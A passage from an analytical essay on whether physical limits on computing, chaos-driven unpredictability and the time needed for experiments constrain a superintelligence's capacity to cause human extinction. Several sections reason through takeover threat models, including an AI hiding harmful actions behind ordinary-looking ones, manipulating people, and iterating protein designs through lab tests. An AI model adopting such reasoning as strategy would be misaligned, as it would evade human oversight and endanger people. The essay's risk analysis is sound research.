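Cannell's count of chips is also out of date, as he expected it would be. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped as much computing power in one quarter of 2026 as two million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip of the kind Cannell was counting, and two million is twice what he had taken to be the world's whole stock. Cannell argues that such growth also gives the rest of the world more computing power and AI assistance, which makes it harder for any single AI to pull ahead.

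### Efficiency and total capacity

Even if the human brain were as efficient as physically possible, it would still run on only about 20 watts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts for its computers.

946,000,000 watts ÷ 20 watts ≈ 47 million

The data centre therefore draws as much power as about 47 million brains. A limit on efficiency caps how much computing a machine can do per joule, but not how many joules it can use. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". Another recalled the comparison that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries far more passengers. Cannell accepted in that discussion that energy would not be the tightest constraint on early AGI, though he expected it to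 become a growing share of the cost.

The figure of 47 million measures electricity, so it can't show how intelligent the data centre's AI is. Chips seem to get less computing out of a joule than brains do. Cannell thinks the brain's work may be equivalent to 10^16 ordinary chip operations a second. At 10^13 operations per joule, 946 megawatts would yield about 10^22 operations a second, enough to match roughly a million brains. Even this figure counts only raw operations, and Cannell points out that the same amount of computing could produce "an AGI or a weather simulation or noise", depending on the software. Skill matters as well as numbers. A million novices could not replace one expert surgeon, although a million competent engineers who never slept could do a great deal that one engineer cannot.

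Still, the example rules out one argument that AI cannot greatly exceed human ability. Anyone who argues from the brain's efficiency also has to show that nobody can make up for poor efficiency by using more power, and developers are already doing that. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Moving data and the end of better chips

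Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks a different physical constraint will soon stop AI progress. He is an expert on making AI models run on less hardware. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that people who predict superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that it happens in physical space. A chip has to bring data together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed to combine data, but have done much less to reduce those needed to move data, which he says grow with the square of the distance.

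Dettmers gives the example of the cache, memory on the chip that holds data the processor will need soon. Chips have several levels of cache, all using the same physical technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data lie further from the processor. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He writes that an engineer could easily build a chip that performed 10^19 operations a second, but it would be useless because the memory could not supply it with data.

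From this Dettmers concludes that GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models, will no longer improve meaningfully. He says their performance for the money peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers can do about twice as many operations as one that handles 16-bit numbers, and a 4-bit chip can double that again. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so there is little left to cut. Dettmers expected the gains from arranging chips better in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

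The end of better chips matters so much to him because each further step of AI progress takes several times as much computing as the last. While chips were improving exponentially, developers could pay for this with a roughly steady budget. Without better chips, the budget has to grow exponentially. In December 2025 he therefore gave the industry "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling", after which he thought further improvement would become physically infeasible. In his view, a superintelligence would face the same limit, because it would have the same chips and the same diminishing returns.

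Dettmers has identified a real constraint that estimates based on the Landauer limit leave out, but he mixes physical limits with technological and economic ones. The speed of light and the size of a memory cell make distant data slower to reach. His claim that engineers have no significant improvements left is a judgement about present chip technology, and exponentially rising costs are an economic obstacle. He also argues that human intelligence has reached an energy limit, because a pregnant woman has to eat for two brains and could not support larger ones. This limit doesn't apply to a data centre, because its owners can build another power station.

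Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud computing company Together AI, published a reply the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often get only about 20 per cent of the operations their chips could theoretically perform, and the share is often below 10 per cent when companies run finished models for users. Fu also called models a "lagging indicator", because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had barely begun to use clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

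Fu's reply weakens the forecast of an early halt more than it weakens the idea of a ceiling. Raising chip use from 20 per cent to 100 would multiply training capacity by five, and developers could do it only once. Dettmers could also answer that chips stand idle largely because they are waiting for data, which is the problem he raised. Fu proposes designing software and hardware together so that less data has to move. How much this can achieve is an engineering question that thermodynamics cannot settle.

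### What has happened since the forecast

The first of Dettmers's two years is almost over, and the growth in computing has not stopped. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention signs of a further slowdown in *The Epoch Brief*, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

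Sales can grow without chips improving, because buyers may be buying more of the same ones. But Broadcom's shipments to Google rose by about 65 per cent in a quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became about a fifth more powerful. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) reports that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic was therefore doing almost 1.8 times as much useful work as the year before.

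Dettmers allowed for some progress in memory and in how chips are arranged, so part of this gain fits his account. His claim about 2018 concerned performance relative to price, and neither result includes prices. But a gain this large is hard to reconcile with the statement that chips no longer improve meaningfully.

He had also suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) found that the best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling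 time at about 3.6 months. On a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. That is about 32 times the 50-minute figure from 20 months earlier, though the two sets of tasks differ.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports the trend more than the exact time horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

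Ramez Naam, whose example of an AI waiting for its new chip Pinker used in 2018, doubts that such tests reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own results also show a weakness in the models' judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). These are good reasons to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means a model can replace a researcher for three working days. They are not evidence of a plateau, because performance on tests and on real work can both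 improve even if real work lags far behind.

Time horizons measure what models can do, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from computing power and how much from better software. This is a serious gap for a forecast about hardware, but it matters less for the question of extinction, because a dangerous AI would be just as dangerous whichever of the two produced it.

There is also some evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development, a process that Dettmers thinks physical constraints will keep from running away. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributed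 most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how firm the estimate is. A doubling of pace over about a year is also much slower than the leap within days that Cannell argued against, and it fits his expectation of fast but continuous progress.

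How long computing capacity can keep growing depends heavily on which limit applies. If present chip designs can still improve 200-fold and AI's share of the world's electricity can rise 100-fold, capacity could grow by a factor of 20,000, which would take roughly 11 years at the current rate of 2.5-fold a year. If chips could instead approach the Landauer limit and the energy supply could grow as far as Davidson and colleagues suggest, growth at the same rate could continue for roughly 30 years. Dettmers's forecast of one or two years holds only if engineers have almost no improvements left and buyers will not pay for many more chips.

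Buyers may indeed stop paying. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their operations bring in. If investors became unwilling to fund the difference, growth could slow sharply within the period Dettmers named, and it could pick up again when computing became cheaper or more profitable.

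## Limits on prediction: chaos and unpredictable systems

More computing power does not always improve predictions. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their starting state grow rapidly and make their distant future unpredictable. Nobody can measure a starting state perfectly, so chaos limits what any mind can predict, however intelligent.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every atom. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that a real superintelligence would know the present only approximately. A small error now usually leads to a small error later, but in a chaotic system the error grows exponentially. In their standard example, the weather, the best simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about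 10 days than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Better instruments help only a little, because each extra day of forecast requires the starting error to shrink by the same factor again.

### The pinball calculation

Jeffrey Heninger worked out such a limit for a simplified game of pinball while at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball that rolls without friction on a flat board and bounces between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two discs is 5 centimetres.

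Imagine two balls that set off side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, where the edge faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave the disc at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. They then travel at least the distance L to the next disc, and by that time the gap between them has grown to at least:

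d × 2L/R = d × (2 × 5)/2 = 5d

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, the error after 12 bounces is:

10^-10 × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 metres

That is 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc, so if one of the two balls hits the centre of a disc, the other misses it.

Thinking harder would not help, because the rules are simple geometry and the missing information is the ball's exact starting position. Measuring that position more precisely helps only a little. A player who knows it to a tenth of a millimetre can predict the ball's path for about four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only about eight more.

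Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision that quantum mechanics allows, but the true limit for an object as heavy as a pinball is much finer. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated that quantum uncertainty blurs the aim of a billiard ball by only about 5 × 10^-17 metres. With that figure, Heninger's formula gives 21 bounces instead of 12, which is still a low, hard limit on prediction. In Albrecht and Phillips's own example, where the balls travel about a metre between collisions, quantum uncertainty dominates after only eight collisions.

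### Plans that need exact foresight

Chaos does rule out one kind of scenario. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a story in which people keep an AI locked in a box and talk to it. The AI says something that makes one of them use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which sets off a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends with factories able to kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict each reaction exactly, which no amount of intelligence would make possible because the chain would pass through a chaotic system somewhere. But Heninger and Johnson admit that they never found the story in writing and that few people's fears depend on it.

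Heninger and Johnson's more important conclusion is that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers fear. A superintelligence might try to control someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. If the brain is chaotic, the simulation will soon stop matching the person. Heninger and Johnson argue that this would happen within about a second even with the most accurate simulation that physics allows, at least for the parts of the brain's behavior that are chaotic.

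The evidence on whether brains are chaotic is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments in which single neurons and small networks behaved chaotically. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Recordings from the whole brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so an error grows at least a millionfold in ten seconds. For normal brain activity, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise. Much of what people do is easy to predict, such as whether they will go to work tomorrow.

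Manipulation seldom requires an exact forecast. A fraudster who emails a million people has no idea which of them will reply, but can be fairly sure that some will. A good salesman watches the customer's face and changes his pitch. Heninger and Johnson accept that statistical predictions of behaviour may be possible. They suggest checking their conclusion against the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but had not yet done so. Their argument counts against precise, lasting control of a particular person, but much less against manipulation by an AI that only needs to persuade enough people, or to find one willing helper among many.

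### Room above human skill

Heninger and Johnson use "headroom" to mean the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill possible. In their examples, tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because most children learn to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. They argue that nobody can plan a pinball shot in which the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, so a superintelligence would have little advantage in planning.

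Critics objected that a limit on prediction does not limit skill. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the web forum LessWrong, one reviewer quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on. Heninger himself had described how they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it safely, and avoid the chaotic part of the board. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the ball's path, but this hardly affects the professionals' scores.

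The critics are right about pinball, and the same mistake affects arguments about AI. Chaos leaves little room to improve forecasts of a particular system. An argument that there is also little room to improve at a wider task, such as running a company or winning a war, must show that success depends on that forecast. Another commenter points out that an AI needs only to beat its human rivals, not to overcome physical limits. A pinball player as good as the best human, who never tired and could play in many places at once, would win every competition.

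A defender of Heninger in the same discussion makes a better case for low ceilings on skill, using the board game Go. Even a perfect player loses to an average one who starts with enough extra stones, so intelligence cannot make up for every shortage of resources or information. That is true, but it means the size of the handicap matters more than the ceiling on skill. A critic replied that people are giving AI systems as many resources and as much information as they can.

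### Does intelligence matter less over long horizons?

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, apply similar reasoning to long-term strategy. They accept that AI may far surpass people in fields such as engineering and hacking, but doubt that it would have the same advantage at plans that unfold over years and involve many people, as a plan to take over the world would.

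Barak and Edelman reason that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence helps most at medium range, where careful analysis still beats the rule of thumb. They also think people overlook that an AI with long-term goals would face humans assisted by AI systems with only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software. They expect a company run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

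The evidence cited is a study of Swedish men by Dal Bó and colleagues, which compared scores on the army's entrance tests across professions. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average, so a score of 1 is higher than about 84 per cent of people's scores.

| Profession | Average cognitive score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
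| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Leaders earn more than doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, the top jobs would go to people in the top 0.1 per cent for that ability, about three standard deviations above average.

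Heninger and Johnson think that Barak and Edelman's argument is partly right. Chaos reduces how much each further gain in intelligence adds, but it does not make the best strategy easy to find, because good rules of thumb can be very hard to discover and apply. The Swedish figures also have a simpler explanation. If leaders need charisma as well as intelligence, and few people have a great deal of both, companies will choose leaders who are less than brilliant even though brilliance would help. Heninger and Johnson conclude that the AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but that nothing shows it to be close to zero.

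In the table, chief executives' scores rise steadily with the size of their company, which is another difficulty for Barak and Edelman. They count a job as long-horizon if its decisions stretch over a long time or affect many people. Chief executives of larger companies affect more people, so by this reasoning intelligence should matter less in their jobs. The data also cover only differences between humans, so they cannot show what would happen if a chief executive thought thousands of times faster than anyone else, or could read every document the company had ever produced.

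A reader of the essay objected more generally that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails. They could answer that they claim only to have shown what is likely, as they write in their disclaimer. Their strongest point is that people would have powerful AI too. This would protect people only if the short-term systems reliably stayed on the human side, and the argument from chaos doesn't show whether they would.

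### Whether the argument would rule out human planning

A common reply to all arguments from chaos is that they would rule out human planning too. If planning requires prediction, and chaos makes the world unpredictable, then people should not have been able to land on the Moon or survive winters in Antarctica.

This refutes the crude claim that chaos makes long-term planning impossible, but not Heninger and Johnson's view that much of the world is predictable and that intelligence remains useful even where there is chaos. A sceptic could still claim that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and that what remains is chaos. That would explain both why humans have succeeded and why AI could not do much better. But it would also mean that science and engineering are almost finished, and nobody has given a good reason to believe this. Chaos therefore remains an objection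 to particular plans, if they would fail at a specific unpredictable step.

### Steering by feedback

The Moon landings also show how people deal with uncertainty. The spacecraft's aim at launch was imperfect, so mission controllers tracked it and corrected its course on the way. Engineers use the term "feedback" for this repeated cycle of measuring and correcting.

Suppose a machine could measure a pinball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge the ball after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disc, and the machine would then correct it. Measurements this precise allow a forecast of only four bounces, but with feedback they could keep the ball on course for as long as the machine kept working.

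In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann predicted that people would learn to control unstable processes. Freeman Dyson later called this a mistake, arguing that a small push in a chaotic system would only lead to another chaotic motion. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that von Neumann was right, according to *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999). A chaotic system keeps passing close to repeating patterns of motion, but it never settles into one because they are all unstable, like a ball balanced on a saddle. Their method is to wait until the system comes near the desired pattern, then slightly adjust a setting, such as a voltage, to push it back each time it drifts. Changes of less than 1 per cent can be enough, and the controller needs no complete model of the system. Experimenters have since used the method on lasers, electrical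 circuits, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015).

Feedback control also has a hard limit, because the controller must receive information at least as fast as the chaos destroys it. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) gives the minimum rate for simple unstable systems, and *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) extends the result to chaotic ones. If each time step multiplies the error by λ, the controller needs at least log₂ λ bits per step. In Heninger's pinball game λ is about 5, so the minimum is about 2.3 bits per bounce. A cheap video camera supplies far more than that, so this requirement is very easy to meet.

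The practical limits are more serious. Dubé and Després warn that noise can make the controller lose control of the system, that the system may take a very long time to come near the desired pattern, and that its behaviour may drift. The method also selects only patterns that the system already contains, so it cannot produce arbitrary outcomes. By 1999, they write, early excitement about controlling brains had given way to "healthy skepticism". A controller with a more modest goal can tolerate some noise. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), small corrections kept a noisy simulated system out of an unwanted state without determining its exact path.

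### Hidden actions and single attempts

Feedback works best when the controller can act openly and often. An AI that meant to harm people would probably have to hide its actions, at least at first, and small actions are easier to hide. In a chaotic system, a small action can grow into a large effect, but this takes time, and to aim the effect the AI must predict the system for all of that time.

In Heninger's game, moving the ball by a centimetre after one bounce takes a push of about 2 millimetres. Moving it by a centimetre after five bounces takes only about 3 micrometres, but the player then has to know the ball's position even more precisely than that to predict where it would have gone without the push. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) found the same trade-off in a simulation of a simple chaotic system, where the controller needed larger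 pushes when it could predict only a short way ahead.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, in which a controller removed water vapour from the air near the sea surface in a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller used a one-hour forecast to decide where to act. It weakened the storm in five of six versions of the experiment, all but the one with the smallest interventions. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, whereas ocean cooling required about 100,000 in an earlier study.

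This supports the reply that control does not need long forecasts, but the method would be little help to someone planning in secret. The controller had to cut evaporation by roughly a quarter to a half wherever it acted, and the right place to act kept moving around the storm. It also received dense, accurate measurements of the whole cyclone every hour. Nobody could do this unnoticed, and Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone can do it yet.

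A large action can still be secret if it looks ordinary. A company can buy advertising, hire staff and change its prices every day without anyone suspecting a hidden purpose, and it can watch the results. Chaos therefore counts much less against schemes that use large, ordinary-looking actions than against schemes that depend on tiny, untraceable pushes.

Unlike a cyclone, people can also push back. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* notes that opponents who observe and respond faster can cancel a disturbance with much less intelligence than was needed to design it. They could also make some choices at random so that nobody could predict them. Cancelling a disturbance works only if people notice it while they can still act, and an AI might well be faster than they are.

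Actions that cannot be repeated cause a different problem. Feedback can still correct errors during a single attempt. A probe landing on Mars, for example, measures its height and adjusts its engines all the way down, but it cannot learn from a crash and try again. A plan that depends on surprise has the same limit, because a failed first attempt would warn everyone. The planners would have to get right beforehand whatever they could not correct along the way. The argument from chaos still has real force against such plans, especially when they depend on how governments and crowds would react to something they have never experienced.

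### Plans that avoid unpredictable details

An AI that understood chaos would not choose a plan that depended on predicting what chaos makes unpredictable. Someone who empties a bucket of water onto the floor cannot predict the path of a single drop, but can be certain that the floor will get wet. Professional pinball players already plan around what they cannot predict. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter says that an AI asked to solve a problem would look for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

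This is the best reply, because it rejects the assumption that a dangerous plan requires exact foresight. But Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems change their overall behaviour unpredictably, so even averages are unreliable. Financial crises and revolutions may be examples. The reply also shows only that chaos does not rule out dangerous plans. Anyone who claims that such a plan would kill everybody still has to describe how it would work.

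A plan that tolerates surprises usually needs more resources than one that relies on foresight. A general who doesn't know which road the enemy will take, for example, has to guard all of them instead of one. The critic of Heninger who mentioned fast control systems similarly calls speed, prediction and power substitutes for one another. An AI that could not foresee events would need to respond faster or use more force. Either would require machines in the right places, and often laboratory experiments to find out what works.

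## Limits on acting in the world: materials, machines and time

To cause mass death, an AI would have to act on the physical world through machines, living things or people, all of which take materials and time. Critics who make this point are usually responding to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI kills everyone with self-replicating machines too small to see.

### The nanomachine scenario

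Yudkowsky described the scenario in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. An AI designs proteins and gets people who don't know its purpose to make and combine them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds tougher machines that he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everybody at the same moment.

He describes this as a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. He expects it would find something better, perhaps a method no human has thought of. Proving that the nanomachines would not work would therefore not refute his main claim.

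But a lower bound needs evidence like any other claim. If nobody can show that the machines would work, the scenario doesn't establish a lower bound, and the belief that a superintelligence could kill everyone needs other evidence. Yudkowsky had used versions of this example for about a decade, presumably because he thought it was his clearest. If it fails, we should be at least a little less confident in the wider claim.

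In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea that microscopic robots could build objects one atom at a time. A major scientific review twenty years later found that the feasibility of this approach "cannot be reliably predicted", as Timothy Lee of Understanding AI notes in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023).

### What laboratories had achieved

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the science behind "diamondoid bacteria" in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase in 2021, and it appears in no scientific paper. The nearest real field is diamond mechanosynthesis. Chemists normally make a compound by mixing the ingredients and letting the molecules collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would hold a few atoms and press them into an exact position, then fetch the next few. Researchers favoured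 diamond-like carbon because it is very strong and stiff. A machine that could build complicated structures this way could also build a copy of itself, and the copies could build more.

From the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to develop the method. It planned to place single groups of atoms first, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

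To show how hard the first stage is, titotal works through one of the group's theoretical papers. A tool has to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, leave the pair there and withdraw. It can't grip single atoms by friction, so it has to form a chemical bond with the pair and later break it. Simulations showed that the pair would readily attach to the surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away takes about 5, and it takes less energy for the pair to come away with the tool than to stay behind. In the group's simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the pair behind in four attempts out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe. Tools would also fuse if they touched, which would be a serious problem for a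 factory with vast numbers of them side by side.

The experiments never got far enough to test any of this. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, the team could not have told whether it had placed an atom correctly. It moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch there. Moriarty also said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with such tools, 33 years after researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms.

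titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, factories of this kind were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts have a poor record of forecasting them. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed they would arrive by 2010.

All these obstacles are engineering limits, and titotal accepts that it is very hard to prove a technology unworkable unless it breaks a law of physics. Titotal also says that the investigation tests one method Yudkowsky proposed, not AI risk as a whole. If any material can be used, titotal thinks it more than 95 per cent likely that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria are possible.

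One commenter objected that the pace of human research is the wrong guide to what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50 per cent, and the chance of a diamond-like one at only 5 per cent. titotal replied that an AI relying on people in a laboratory would be held to human pace, and that to work without them it would first need people to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. The commenter answered that the people would only do physical work for the AI, and that an AI in command of an obedient nation might have its automated laboratory in under a year.

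Both sides admitted that their numbers were guesses. But the obedient nation matters more, because an AI that commanded a whole country would already have much of the power that the nanomachines were supposed to provide. It would have had to get that power without them.

### Living cells as a benchmark

Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency, makes a similar argument about nanomachines. Living cells are nanomachines that copy themselves, and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* claims that they copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least energy that physics allows. Cannell concludes that no superintelligence will ever build replicators that are much more energy-efficient than living cells.

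If Cannell is right, this is one of the few hard limits in the debate that applies directly to a weapon in an extinction scenario. It would rule out artificial replicators that outgrow living things by getting far more work out of each joule. But the limit covers only how efficiently a replicator uses energy, and its spread also depends on other factors. A bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth within two days if its food never ran out. Cells also collect energy much less efficiently than Cannell says they use it. Plants typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20 per cent into electricity. Nor does an invader need to be more efficient than native species. European rabbits overran much of Australia because they had plenty of food and few enemies.

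Yudkowsky also expects artificial machines to be tougher than living ones, because strong chemical bonds hold diamond together while much weaker forces keep proteins in shape. A reply titled *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that there are several kinds of strength. A large diamond crystal, for example, withstands a blow less well than some materials made of protein. Weak forces are also useful because, as titotal notes, a machine that repeatedly picks things up and puts them down needs to be able to let go. An artificial replicator might therefore gain toughness but lose the flexibility that lets cells repair and rebuild themselves.

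Cells are evidence both for and against Cannell's conclusion. They show that self-replicating machines are possible, so no law of physics can forbid them. His argument only counts against a drastic improvement on life.

### Experiments take time

The essay *Contra EY* (2022), written a week after *AGI Ruin*, argues that Yudkowsky wrongly assumes an AI could make an entirely new technology work without trial and error. Human inventors have never managed this. The Wright brothers took four years to build an aeroplane that flew, and mass production took another 23. Researchers first made the kind of RNA used in some vaccines in 1984, and the first mass-produced vaccine of this type came 36 years later. Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but it relied on those earlier decades of research. The essay predicts that an AI would need at least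 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

That figure depends on which event it is counted from. The essay counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Inventors also spent only part of those years waiting for experiments to finish. They spent the rest looking for money, waiting for customers and following bad ideas, and an AI might avoid much of that.

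A simple formula shows how far faster thinking can help. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on physical work, such as building equipment and waiting for results. If an AI did all the thinking instantly and the physical work took as long as before, the project would speed up by a factor of:

1/f

If a project would take people 30 years, and a fifth of that time is physical work such as experiments, an AI that did the rest almost instantly could finish in six years. It could finish in a week only if the physical work took less than 1/1,500 of the 30 years. The need for experiments is therefore a very strong objection to scenarios that go from a first idea to a finished weapon in days, but a much weaker one to scenarios that take six years.

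The AI might also reduce the physical work by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once, but this has limits. Engineers usually test concrete after 28 days because it hardens slowly, and a cleverer engineer would still have to wait for it to harden.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Yudkowsky often recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without a planet-sized computer. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many of them with great accuracy on ordinary hardware, which is a good reason to be cautious about calling a problem unsolvable. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no comparable data exist for machines that nobody has built. The equations of quantum mechanics can be solved exactly only in the simplest cases, and titotal says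 that good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

### What AI can design, and what still needs testing

Recent results in protein design indicate how much laboratory work a capable AI can skip. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task researchers usually leave to specialised models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

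The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 per cent, though the two figures come from separate experiments. GPT-6 did much better when it only had to rewrite parts of antibodies that already worked. For one group of small antibodies, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70 per cent) attached to their targets.

Nine out of ten of the new designs failed, so the laboratory was still indispensable. How much this would hold an AI back depends on whether it can run tests. Suppose a machine needs 20 new protein parts, and each design has a 10.9 per cent chance of working. If the AI has to get every part right at the first attempt, its chance of success is:

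0.109^20 ≈ 6 × 10^-20

This is practically zero. Suppose instead that the AI can test 40 designs for each part, 800 in all. It then has a 99 per cent chance of finding a working design for any given part, and about an 82 per cent chance of finding one for all 20. Real machines would be much harder to design, because their parts must also work together and do more than attach to a target. But the comparison shows why the argument over trial and error matters, since an AI with no laboratory would have almost no chance of success and one with an ordinary laboratory might have a good one.

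OpenAI's researchers accept that calculations are a poor substitute for tests. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, says that computer-only evaluations are "often of limited value" because improvements in them may not carry over to the real world. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise says that AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics and physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

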